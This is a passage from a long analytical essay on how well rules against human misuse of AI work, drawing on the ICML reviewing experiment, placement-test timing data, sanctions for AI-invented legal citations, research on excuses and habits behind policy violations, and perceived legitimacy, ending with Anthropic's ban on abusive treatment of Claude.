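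The experiment doesn't show how much each part of the arrangement contributed to the 12.8-point effect. Reviewers had agreed to the policy, saw a reminder of it on every paper they were assigned, and knew that they could lose their own submissions. The rejection of 497 papers can't have contributed much, because the organisers announced it when most reviews were already in. Any effect of the rejections on other people would show up at later conferences, where the same trick may no longer catch anyone. Some survey respondents called the trick "already obsolete", since reviewers and newer models can get around it.

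The rule alone seems to have been enough to stop many reviewers from using an LLM. Of the 609 who explained why they hadn't used one, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy, though many gave other reasons too. Those who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. The permissive policy left more room for that uncertainty, and 36.5% of the respondents under it reported at least one use that it explicitly prohibited, such as brainstorming feedback or drafting part of the review.

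Reducing LLM use made almost no difference to the conference's decisions. Kim and colleagues also randomly moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the papers that stayed under the permissive policy, and the average scores were nearly identical. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. These results offer little support for a ban meant to improve decisions, but some authors don't want an LLM to read their unpublished work. Authors had insisted on the ban for 29.4% of the papers.

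### Tests with and without a supervisor

More than 400 American colleges use a test, ALEKS PPL, to decide which mathematics course new students may take. Some students take it at a campus testing centre with a human supervisor, and others take it remotely and unsupervised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined 12.2 million response times from the test for signs of AI use.

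The study compared response times on two kinds of question. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and have the answer in seconds, but a question that requires them to read and adjust an interactive graph is much harder to give to a chatbot. If students had become quicker, or the test had changed, response times should have fallen for both. A fall in the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems, starting when ChatGPT came out, suggests that students were using AI.

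In unsupervised tests, response times for word problems fell by 1.1% a quarter relative to graph problems, or 11.6% over eleven quarters. They did not fall in supervised tests.

The 11.6% fall is an average across students who used AI and students who didn't, so the share of AI use needed to explain it depends on how much time a chatbot saves. If a chatbot halves the time, AI use in about 18% of responses to word problems would produce the whole fall. If it saves three-quarters of the time, 9% would be enough.

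The students' answers fit the same explanation. On randomly assigned questions, the odds of getting a word problem right, relative to a graph problem, rose by 85% in unsupervised tests and fell by 25% in supervised ones. If half the students used to answer a question correctly, after these changes about 65% would do so without a supervisor and about 43% with one. Rismanchian and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because students had let AI do their practice problems and so had learned less. The fall is less certain than the response-time result, since it comes from only 6,698 answers and could plausibly be anything from 2% to 44%.

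The researchers did not observe AI use directly, and four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which owns the test. Colleges also chose when to supervise, and often left a student's first attempt unsupervised. But a difference that was there all along can't explain why the trends separated after ChatGPT's release. It is also hard to think of anything other than AI that would speed up answers to only one kind of question, and only when students were unsupervised.

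Supervision makes opening a chatbot difficult as well as risky, so the result is better evidence of what happens when a ban is physically enforced than of how students respond to fear of punishment. Supervision also works only while students are being watched. On the company's ordinary learning platform, where students practise unsupervised, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters.

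### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have punished careless AI use more publicly than anyone else. Lawyers may generally use AI, but whoever signs a filing is responsible for its citations, and chatbots sometimes invent cases. In June 2023, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* after two lawyers submitted fake cases from ChatGPT. The story was widely publicized, and Willison (2025) recalled in *AI Hallucination Cases* hoping that it would keep many lawyers from making the same mistake.

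It plainly didn't protect all of them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries that involved a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October.

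Some judges have concluded that the penalties were too light. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco called reprimands and modest fines "insufficient deterrents". If they worked, Manasco wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite" (quoted in the Daily Journal). Manasco disqualified the three lawyers responsible, whose firm already had AI policies and had warned its staff, according to EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*. The following spring, Manasco imposed $47,000 in sanctions on another lawyer and that lawyer's former firm (The Volokh Conspiracy, *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions*, 2026).

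Manasco's inference is too quick, because lawyers who read about the fines and started checking their citations don't appear in any database. The number of cases is roughly

*N* × *f* × *d*

where *N* is the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, *f* is the share of these that go to court with an invented citation, and *d* is the chance that the court notices and writes about it. Penalties are supposed to lower *f*, but the count can rise while *f* falls.

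If cases continue at the pace of the first nine months, 2026 will end with about 460 involving American lawyers, 2.2 times as many as in 2025. If AI-assisted filings and the chance of detection each increased by half, the count would be 2.25 times as high even if lawyers were just as careless as before. If each doubled, *f* must have fallen by almost half to produce the projected count. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so we can't choose between these possibilities.

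The chance of detection has presumably gone up. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, and Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker. The database is also better known now, and many of its entries credit people other than Charlotin with finding the decision.

The tools also affect *f*. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one fake at the lower rate and 49% at the higher. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Lawyers could therefore have filed more fake citations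 without becoming less careful.

The total size of the database is a first hint that the problem may have stopped accelerating. EDRM reported 234 cases worldwide in the summer of 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 at the end of December. The later figures come from Charlotin's page and from Vaquill.

| Date | Cases in the database | Added per month since the previous date |
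|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 234 | |
| End of December 2025 | 712 | about 95 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | about 160 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 150 |

If AI use by lawyers and the public kept growing through 2026, a steady flow of new cases would mean fewer fakes per AI-assisted filing. But judges may also have stopped writing about routine incidents, and Charlotin may add a decision to the database well after the court issued it. Even a real slowdown could have come from better checking tools or better models.

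Comparing lawyers with everyone else gives a better indication of the effect of penalties. Most of the American entries (885 of 1,492) involve people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose and often receive only a warning. If the threat of punishment restrained lawyers, their cases should have grown more slowly than other people's. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a slightly later count of what appears to be the same database, in which 1,264 of 2,203 cases date from 2026. About 62% of the American lawyers' cases are from that year, compared with about 56% of all other cases. Lawyers' cases have therefore grown at least as fast as other people's, although lawyers may have taken up AI later, which would hide some deterrence.

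The penalties have also been lighter than the headlines suggest. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The largest sum was $110,204. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, a national record according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Punishment can also be slow. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes $3,000 sanctions that a Delaware judge imposed on two lawyers for a brief from the previous year. The 2026 count therefore includes filings made before many of the harshest penalties, so it can't yet show their full effect.

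Heavier fines would probably also do little because lawyers who cite nonexistent cases rarely do so on purpose. They fail to check the citations, often for lack of time, and a lawyer who trusts the tool sees almost no chance of being punished for that, however large the fine. Publicity could still help, even if the fines were trivial, by teaching lawyers that chatbots invent cases.

According to Demir, the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations are not fabricated. Under the Texas rule, lawyers would have to address the question as they file, much as authors do when they fill in BMJ's submission form. If only one of the states adopts its rule, researchers could compare how the number of fabricated citations changes in each state's courts, which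 would be a better test than the national count.

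## Excuses and habits

Most of the lawyers who cited invented cases in their filings had probably never weighed a fine against the time they would save. Deterrence theory doesn't explain their behavior well, because it assumes that people compare the benefit of an act with the expected penalty and how wrong the act seems to them. Someone acting from habit doesn't make this comparison, so a heavier or more likely penalty has no effect until something interrupts them. Other people do make the comparison, but first find an excuse that makes the act seem less wrong.

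Suppose pasting a client's file into a chatbot would save an employee work worth 50 units. The expected penalty is 20 and the employee's moral reluctance is normally 40, a total of 60, so the employee refrains. Facing a deadline, the employee decides that the client would rather have the report on time, and the moral reluctance falls to 5. The total is now 25, so the employee pastes the file. A colleague who has pasted files every day since before the rule existed may do the same without thinking about the rule. The two violations would look identical in the company's logs, but they have different causes and probably need different remedies.

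### The excuses

In 1957, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that young offenders could break laws they believed in because they used "techniques of neutralization", excuses that suspended a rule for the occasion without rejecting it. *Neutralization Tendencies in Information Systems Security Violations* calls this temporary relief from moral constraint "drift" (King and Paul, 2024).

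The first five techniques in the table are Sykes and Matza's, and later researchers added the rest. The examples are invented.

| Technique | What an employee might say about AI |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "Nobody told me the rule covered the chatbot in my browser." |
| Denial of injury | "No one is harmed if I remove the names." |
| Denial of the victim | "This client sends everything late, so they have only themselves to blame." |
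| Condemnation of the condemners | "The managers who wrote the ban use ChatGPT themselves." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I did it for the team." |
| Defence of necessity | "The deadline left no choice." |
| Metaphor of the ledger | "I follow all the other security rules, so I've earned an exception." |
| Entitlement | "How I write my own emails is my business." |
| Relative acceptability | "Other people paste in whole contracts." |
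| Defence by comparison | "I could have done something much worse." |
| Everybody does it | "The whole department uses it." |
| Postponement | "I'll worry about the policy after the launch." |
| Claim of individuality | "I don't care what the IT department thinks of me." |

Some ICML reviewers gave such reasons for using AI. Those who blamed their workload were using the defence of necessity, and those who blamed unclear rules were denying responsibility.

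*New Insights into the Justifiability of Organizational Information Security Policy Noncompliance* (Soliman and Mohammadnazar, 2022) reports on interviews with 18 staff at a Nordic university about its security policy. Fourteen denied responsibility, 13 criticised the policy or the people behind it, and 13 said their violations did no harm. Eight people used each of three other excuses that the researchers had not seen in earlier work: that the policy existed only to protect the employer legally, that it suited other workplaces better, and that they had their own rules.

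All three would be easy to apply to AI. A marketing team could say that a ban on chatbots makes sense for a bank, and an experienced user could claim to know what is safe to paste. People who followed their own rules tended to point to their record, and one said that their habit had been "quite successful thus far". Such a record is weak evidence of safety for AI, because an employee may never find out that a pasted file has leaked.

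### Whether excuses cancel penalties

*Neutralization* (2010) is the best-known test of these ideas in information security. Siponen and Vance gave employees stories in which a manager copied customer data to an unencrypted USB drive, left a computer logged in or shared a password. The employees rated how likely they would be to do the same, what penalties they would expect and how far they accepted six excuses, such as that it is all right to violate a security policy "to get a job done".

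Employees who expected formal penalties were less inclined to copy the manager (a correlation of −0.28), as were those who expected informal penalties, such as losing colleagues' respect (−0.30). The correlations for excuses were larger, from 0.34 for denial of responsibility to 0.66 for appeal to higher loyalties. Jiang and colleagues' *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* reports that neither kind of penalty had a significant effect once excuses were included in the statistical model.

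The correlations show how this can happen. Appeal to higher loyalties correlates at −0.34 with expecting formal penalties. In a simplified model with only that excuse and formal penalties, the coefficient for penalties would be

(−0.28 + 0.66 × 0.34) / (1 − 0.34²) ≈ −0.06

Among employees who accept the excuse equally, the link between expected penalties and intention almost disappears. Excuses may cancel the threat's effect. But the threat may instead work by making excuses harder to accept, in which case holding excuses constant hides a real effect of penalties.

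The strongest excuse in the study is close to the outcome it predicts. In all three stories, the violation is expected to save the company time. Someone who would copy the manager for that reason can hardly deny that it is all right to break a policy to get a job done. The 0.66 may therefore be partly due to both questions measuring the same thing.

The study is also a weak test of whether the fear of being caught matters. Siponen and Vance dropped a question about the overall chance of formal sanctions and kept two that asked how likely punishment would be "if management learned" of the violation. An employee who expected to be fired if caught, but saw almost no chance of being caught, would score high on both. Cheng and colleagues (2014) did measure the perceived chance of detection, in a model that combined deterrence with excuses. They found that this perceived chance reduced personal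 internet use at work, while the severity of punishment did not. Excuses may therefore weaken the fear of punishment without removing the fear of being caught.

A larger survey again found no significant effect of penalties. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, questioned 615 employees of one multinational company in 48 countries. Accepting excuses raised the intention to break the rules (coefficient 0.20), and shame lowered it (−0.12). The belief that the act was morally wrong also lowered it, and had a much larger effect than either excuses or shame (−0.47).

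Vance and colleagues also told some randomly chosen respondents that the person in the story knew the act broke company policy. This made no significant difference to the answers. Many respondents may already have known the rule, because every story described a violation of their own employer's policy. Still, the result gives employers little reason to hope that repeating a rule will persuade people who have an excuse ready.

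*The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* (2025) tested whether excuses weaken the effect of penalties by surveying 246 UK employees about removable devices and unsafe links. Expected penalties had less influence on the intention to comply among employees who accepted excuses more readily. Because it makes this comparison, the study supports Siponen and Vance's explanation more directly than their own analysis does, though it also relies on what people said they would do.

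### Which comes first, the excuse or the violation

People may also make up an excuse after breaking a rule, to feel better about it or to satisfy whoever is asking. In Soliman and Mohammadnazar's interviews, many of the staff who denied responsibility did so when the interviewer showed them the policy and they realised they had never seen it or had forgotten what it said. This is a fairly clear sign that the excuse came afterwards, since they couldn't have excused themselves beforehand from a rule they didn't know or remember.

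A story about someone else partly avoids the problem, since respondents have not committed the act in the story, but they may still be defending something similar they have done. The stories also give everyone the same facts. Two of Siponen and Vance's three stories mention that the company recently reprimanded an employee for the same violation, and neither has a version without the reprimand. The study can show that people who accept excuses are more willing to imagine breaking a rule, but not that the excuse came first or what a real reprimand would do.

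Whether an excuse comes before or after a violation matters less when people do the same thing every day. An employee who invents an excuse on Monday evening to feel better about pasting a file into an AI model can use it on Tuesday morning before pasting another. Employers might therefore prevent repeated violations by rebutting excuses, even if the first violation happened without one.

King and Paul cite a 2019 study by D'Arcy and Teh that examined whether the frustration and fatigue of dealing with security requirements lead people to excuse violations. It found that the same person's tendency to make excuses varied over time. An employee who sincerely rejects an excuse in a training session may therefore accept it on a bad afternoon.

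### Answering excuses in advance

If excuses help cause violations, rebutting them should reduce violations. Barlow and colleagues (2013) tested short messages rebutting excuses for breaking a password policy. Soliman and Mohammadnazar explain that a message against denial of injury would stress that harm is always possible. In a scenario experiment, the rebuttals lowered people's intention to break the policy about as much as messages about punishment did. This is encouraging for rebuttals, but it also counts against the idea that excuses make threats useless. A second study by Barlow and colleagues, in 2018, also found that brief written rebuttals reduced people's intention to violate a policy.

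Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2020), in *Can Individuals’ Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*, tried a longer version at an energy company's office in the United Arab Emirates. Of the 98 employees, 87 attended a 90-minute session on passwords. They all learned the policy, discussed their own passwords and learned a quick way to make strong, memorable ones. In some sessions, with 66 attendees in total, the trainer also explained why eight common excuses don't justify using a weak password and demonstrated the damage a weak password could do.

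Compared with the other 21 employees, those who heard the rebuttals became less accepting of five of the eight excuses, including denial of injury and the defence of necessity. Their intention to use strong passwords also rose more. The difference between the groups accounted for about 10% of the variation in that intention, a medium-to-large effect by the usual standards. The training did not significantly change acceptance of the other three excuses (entitlement, relative acceptability and defence by comparison), but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

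The employees chose their sessions to fit their schedules, so they were not randomly assigned to groups, though the groups gave similar answers beforehand. A more serious problem is that they filled in the second questionnaire before leaving the room. The trained employees had just heard that "I had no time" was a bad excuse, so they knew which answer the trainer wanted. The comparison group had not heard this. Three weeks later the effect seemed to have lasted, but only 20 of the trained employees replied, and the researchers did not ask the comparison group. They also did not check anyone's passwords.

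The trainer answered the complaint that strong passwords take too long by pointing to the quick method everyone had learned. An employer could similarly answer "the deadline left no choice" by showing staff that an approved AI tool does the same job just as fast. If no such tool exists, the excuse may be true.

Soliman and Mohammadnazar warn against trying to train away every justification, because sometimes the rule needs correcting. The university's policy banned all personal use of work computers, and one interviewee pointed out that obeying it would mean carrying two computers. Courts also distinguish good excuses from bad ones, for example by accepting self-defence as a justification for killing someone.

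A clear exception is often the best response to an excuse that is partly true. "No one is harmed if I remove the names" is reasonable for a complaint about a late parcel, but not for a contract whose terms identify the client. The rule could allow such complaints and forbid such contracts, with an example of each. It is also harder for employees to claim they had no choice if a manager can approve urgent requests within ten minutes.

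Exceptions make a policy's effect harder to measure. If 40 of 100 workers paste text into an AI model after removing the names, and their employer starts to allow this, compliance rises by up to 40 percentage points even though nobody has changed what they do. Any benefit would come from workers who stop pasting text that is still forbidden.

### Acting without deciding

A habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision. An employee who has often opened a chatbot on receiving a long email may eventually do so automatically. Frequent use is not always habitual, because someone can use a chatbot every day and think about it each time. Veselovsky and colleagues found that frequent AI users were more likely to use AI for the study's summarising task. Habit is one possible reason, but those workers may also have been better at using AI or thought more highly of its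 output.

Researchers usually measure habit with a questionnaire. *Between Habit and Control* (Pfaff, Rampold and colleagues, 2024) uses one in which people report whether they comply with security policies frequently, automatically, without thinking and as part of their routine. But people may be bad at reporting what they do without thinking. The questionnaire also measures the habit of complying, whereas the obstacle to an AI ban is often the habit of using AI. To measure that habit, researchers could use logs to check whether someone opens the chatbot at the same point in a task each time, and whether they keep doing so when it no longer helps.

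In *Motivating IS Security Compliance* (2012), Vance, Siponen and Pahnila found that employees who habitually complied with security policies had a stronger intention to comply in future. *Toward a Unified Model of Information Security Policy Compliance* (2018), by Moody, Siponen and Pahnila, compared eleven theories, including deterrence and neutralization, and combined elements of them into one model, which kept habit as an influence on intention.

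These findings about habits of compliance are useful, but measuring intention is an awkward way to test a theory of habit. Someone with a strong chatbot habit can sincerely intend to obey a ban and still open the chatbot an hour later, yet a survey of intentions would count that person as a success for the policy.

Time pressure probably makes habits stronger. Pfaff and colleagues cite psychological research in which people under stress process less information and fall back on automatic behaviour. They designed an experiment in which participants answer eight emails, four of which ask them to break a security policy by, for example, sending a password. Some participants get only eight minutes, although people in a pilot study took twelve on average. The researchers predict that for them the chance of detection will matter less and the habit of complying will matter more. The paper does not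 report results. If the prediction is right, a deadline should help a new AI rule only where obeying it is already routine, and would make staff who are used to a forbidden chatbot more likely to go back to it.

An experiment by Khansa and colleagues (2017) suggests how a new rule might affect habits and excuses. They surveyed people about personal browsing at work. A month later, they asked the same people to imagine that their company had just announced monitoring and penalties, then surveyed them again. In the first survey, people's intentions depended mostly on their own past behavior and what others did. Excuses and perceived risk had a significant influence only in the second survey.

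One explanation is that people don't need an excuse for a habit that nobody has challenged. An announcement makes them think about the habit, and those who want to continue then look for an excuse. The experiment used an imaginary announcement and again measured intentions, so it can't show how long this attention would last in a real office.

### Prompts that people stop noticing

An employer can interrupt a habit or change the situation that triggers it. The experiment by Jenkins and colleagues is good evidence for interruption, because a reminder just before the risky moment greatly increased the share of students who kept a client's details private. Records from a real workplace also support interruption. Glassman and colleagues (2015) compared three parts of an internet filter, which blocked sites, set a quota or asked for confirmation. According to the summary by Jiang and colleagues,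 asking for confirmation reduced personal browsing the most.

But each student in the Jenkins experiment saw only two reminders. People who see the same message many times a day gradually stop responding to it, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight. The researchers also ran a three-week field experiment with warnings about the permissions that phone apps requested. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

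Habituation is easy to confuse with making excuses, since in both cases the person is shown a warning and carries on. Someone with an excuse could describe the warning and explain why they thought it didn't apply, which a habituated person couldn't do because they have stopped noticing it. Arguing with a habituated person is pointless unless the message first gets their attention.

Many employers could put a notice about confidential data above every chatbot conversation. If an employee makes 20 requests a day and only one includes client data, the notice appears 100 times a week and is irrelevant 95 times, so the employee would probably learn to ignore it. A warning that appears only when the software detects an account number or a contract would appear about five times a week and would usually be relevant. But it would miss some confidential text, so the employer has to weigh the risk of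 missing confidential data against the risk that employees ignore the warnings.

Changing the default avoids this tradeoff because it doesn't depend on employees' attention. If the browser's AI button opens the approved tool, an employee who clicks it out of habit complies with the rule. This works only on devices that the employer controls.

### Two years of daily use

If a company bans personal chatbot accounts, an employee who has used one every working day for two years probably opens it automatically. The employee can also excuse continued use by pointing to two years without visible harm, a good record at work and colleagues who do the same.

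Suppose that in the month after the announcement there are 100 occasions when the employee would previously have used the account. On 60, the employee uses it out of habit. On the other 40, the employee remembers the ban but finds an excuse half the time, which brings the total to 80 violations. The table uses these made-up figures to compare a rebuttal that halves how often the employee accepts an excuse with a prompt that always makes the employee stop and think.

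| Remedy | Violations from habit | Violations with an excuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Rebuttal | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Prompt | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Rebuttal and prompt | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The rebuttal alone prevents 10 violations and the prompt alone prevents 30, but together they prevent 55. The rebuttal can only help when the employee is thinking about the rule, and the prompt makes that happen more often. The prompt also more than doubles the number of excused violations, so a manager who interviewed staff afterwards might wrongly conclude that the prompt had made them more defiant.

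The prompt's effect would fade, so the company would do better to use it mainly in the first weeks, while it redirects the old chatbot's address to an approved tool. The company would also have to explain why two years without a known leak doesn't prove the account was safe, and say which everyday uses are still allowed. If the approved tool can't do the work, neither remedy is likely to work for long.

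The redirect also gives the company some evidence of the cause. An employee acting from habit will often use whichever tool opens, while one who picks up a phone to reach the old account has made a decision. SiliconANGLE's *Shadow AI* (2025) describes such a case at a multinational retail chain that blocked all generative AI websites. Katie Smith, who worked there in data analytics and finance, still used a personal ChatGPT account for help with work emails. She could hardly have done that out of habit, and another reminder of the rule would probably have made little difference.

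## Whether people accept the rule as legitimate

Some people remember a rule, have an excuse ready, expect nobody to catch them, and still follow it. One explanation is perceived legitimacy, the belief that whoever made the rule was entitled to make it and that people ought to follow it. People may also follow a rule because they agree with it, fear punishment or trust the rule-maker. These motives are easy to confuse with perceived legitimacy because all four produce the same behaviour while the rule is in force and someone is checking, but they can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. The table describes four hypothetical employees of a firm that bans personal chatbot accounts, each of whom complies for only one of these reasons.

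| Reason for avoiding the account | If nobody monitored it | If the firm only advised against it | If the firm said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: "Pasting client data there is wrong." | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Fear: "I could lose my job." | Uses it | Uses it | Uses it |
| Trust: "The firm knows which tools are safe." | Avoids it | Avoids it | Uses it |
| Legitimacy: "It's the firm's decision to make." | Avoids it | Uses it | Uses it |

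An employee who agrees with the ban would avoid the account anyway, so the ban doesn't change that person's behaviour. People who accept a rule as legitimate may follow it even if they neither agree with it nor fear the penalty. In practice, employees have mixed reasons for complying, and surveys often fail to separate them.

### Fair procedures

Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) is the classic study of legitimacy. Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought punishment was and how wrong they thought the offences were. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they had been treated fairly, which included being able to give their side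 and being treated the same as other people, and less on whether they had got the result they wanted.

In *Designing electronic use policies to enhance employee perceptions of fairness*, Henle, Kohut and Booth (2009) applied this idea to company rules on email and internet use. They cite two explanations for why procedures matter. One is that employees look to procedures for signs of how much the organisation values them. The other is that people judge procedures against a few general standards, including consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy and a way to correct mistakes.

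In one experiment, 284 business students each read a randomly assigned version of an imaginary company's policy and rated its fairness on a seven-point scale.

| What the policy said | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Zero tolerance for violations | 4.84 |
| Fixed steps, such as a warning, then loss of access, then dismissal | 4.80 |
| Managers decide the penalty | 4.34 |
| Appeal to higher management | 4.84 |
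| Appeal to fellow employees | 4.72 |
| No appeal | 4.47 |

Letting managers decide the penalty lowered the rating by about half a standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the average). Allowing appeals to higher management raised it by about 0.4 standard deviations. In a separate experiment with 129 students, it made no significant difference whether employees signed the policy or accepted it just by using the system, or whether the company monitored everyone or only suspects.

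*Fair workplace regulation of internet usage* (2014) found that internet rules seemed fairer if they did not require immediate dismissal, which seems to conflict with the popularity of zero tolerance. But the students read only that there was "zero tolerance", with no mention of dismissal. They may have liked the consistency without realising how heavy the penalty could be.

### Fairness and behaviour at work

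Henle and colleagues then surveyed 113 employees about their own companies' policies. Employees whose companies had formal discipline or an appeals process again rated the policy as fairer (correlations of 0.33 and 0.35). But fairness ratings were almost unrelated to how often employees used the internet at work for personal purposes (−0.07). Periodic monitoring was correlated with less personal use (−0.18).

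The survey covered only 113 people, so the true correlation between fairness and personal use could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.12. Even at −0.25, and assuming that fairness was the cause, a policy that raised fairness by half a standard deviation would reduce personal use by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The survey asked about the fairness of one policy, but employees may respond more to how fairly their employer treats them in general. Henle and colleagues cite earlier research that linked this broader sense of fairness to less personal browsing. Zoghbi‐Manrique‐de‐Lara (2009) argues in *Inequity, conflict, and compliance dilemma as causes of cyberloafing* that unfair procedures lead to cyberloafing by putting employees in conflict with the organisation's rules.

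A larger study is no more encouraging. Khansa, Barkhi and colleagues (2017), in *Cyberloafing in the workplace*, asked 532 American workers to imagine that their employer had started to track the websites they visited. A weekly report went to management in one version and only to the employee in the other. Workers thought the private report was slightly fairer, but intended to browse slightly more under it. The group that read about the private report was noticeably younger, which may explain part of that difference.

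In the full statistical model, workers who thought the plan fairer intended to browse a little more (a coefficient of 0.13) and to be more loyal to the company (0.32). The simple correlation between fairness and intended browsing was only 0.03, so this is weak evidence that fairness increases browsing. It is better evidence that fairness can improve relations with staff without making them follow a particular rule.

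But fairness is only one source of legitimacy, and none of these studies measured whether employees thought the company was entitled to make the rule. Son's 2011 survey of 602 American employees measured legitimacy more directly. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* reports that neither the certainty nor the severity of punishment significantly predicted compliance once Son's model included perceived legitimacy and how well the rules matched employees' own values.

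Before that adjustment, both were associated with more compliance, so legitimacy and values must overlap considerably with expected punishment. A single measure combining legitimacy and values would fully account for the correlation of 0.26 between certainty and compliance if it correlated at about 0.5 with each of them. The people who expected the company to catch violators would then often be the same people who accepted its rules.

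Part of this overlap may arise because enforcement shows that the company takes a rule seriously, which makes the rule seem more legitimate. Son's model would then understate the effect of enforcement. And because believing that a rule matches one's values is close to agreeing with it, Son's result doesn't show that legitimacy alone makes punishment unimportant.

In Jaeger and colleagues' 2021 survey, the threat of punishment mattered mainly to employees who complied reluctantly, which suggests that the reasons people comply vary between employees. Colleagues' disapproval also mattered to this group. If legitimacy were enough by itself, its effect should have been clearest among these employees, since they followed rules they didn't like. But the group excluded people who disliked the rules and broke them, so it may overrepresent those who comply out of fear.

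### The argument for legitimacy over punishment

Despite these mixed results, there is a reasonable argument that organisations should worry more about legitimacy than about penalties:

1. People who see a rule as legitimate are more likely to follow it.
2. They are more likely to follow it because they see it as legitimate.
3. Legitimacy works even when nobody is watching, while a threat works only on people who think they might be caught.
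4. Organisations can make their rules more legitimate at a reasonable cost.

If all four are true, an organisation that rarely detects violations should gain more from legitimacy than from heavier penalties.

The third premise is the most convincing. In the decision rule from deterrence theory, legitimacy raises *m*, the moral and social disincentive to breaking the policy, which doesn't depend on the chance of punishment. If an employee thinks the chance of punishment is 1%, the penalty would have to increase by 1,000 units to have the same effect as a 10-unit increase in *m*. But we can't tell from this which increase is easier to achieve.

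The second premise is much less certain, because the evidence consists mostly of correlations. Complying with a rule may lead people to approve of it. Someone who has given up a useful chatbot may prefer to think that the ban was sensible, since otherwise the sacrifice was pointless. Tyler's repeat interviews partly answer this objection, because people's earlier views can be compared with their later behaviour. But a law-abiding character formed long before the first interview could still explain both.

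Evidence from AI use has the same problem. Many ICML reviewers said they had avoided LLMs to comply with the policy. Some may have done so because they thought the conference was entitled to decide, and others because they agreed with the ban or feared for their own papers.

The fourth premise is half supported. Fixed penalties and an appeals process cost a large employer little, and Henle and colleagues' experiment shows that they make a policy seem fairer. But none of these studies randomly assigned real employees to a fairer procedure and then recorded whether they broke fewer rules.

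Another objection is that people who mean harm may not care whether a rule is legitimate. A fraudster is unlikely to stop because an AI company consulted its users. Legitimacy might still influence people around the fraudster, such as a colleague who could report the scheme or a business customer who has to enforce the developer's rules, but this doesn't help much when the fraudster works alone. The argument therefore seems reasonable for everyday violations but weak for deliberate misuse.

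### Two bans with the same penalty

Anthropic threatens the same range of penalties for any suspected violation of its usage policy. The policy forbids modifying a biological agent to make it deadlier or easier to transmit. Since November 12, 2026, it has also forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company will apply the cruelty ban only in extreme cases where the behaviour has no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and model testing remain acceptable.

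Suppose Anthropic closed one account because its owner had tried to make a virus more contagious, and another because its owner had insulted Claude for weeks for no reason. There seem to be no data on how users would judge the two decisions. In practice, the two violations may lead to different penalties. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the main response to abuse is for Claude to end the conversation.

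Nearly everyone would probably accept the first closure, but this would reveal little about Anthropic's legitimacy, because most people already think that nobody should make biological weapons.

The second closure is a better test because many people disagree with the reason for the ban. In *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?*, the columnist McCarthy wrote, "You can't be cruel to a toaster," and took the same view of computer programs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a debate over user control and whether to treat software like a person. CubicleZombie's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it is better to be careful because nobody knows whether AI can be conscious.

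A user who finds that case unconvincing could still accept the ban the way people accept a restaurant's dress code. The restaurant belongs to someone else, the rule is easy to follow, and there are other places to eat. A novelist or a safety tester might accept the ban less readily, because Anthropic decides what counts as "needless". Their acceptance would depend on whether they expected the company to apply its exceptions fairly.

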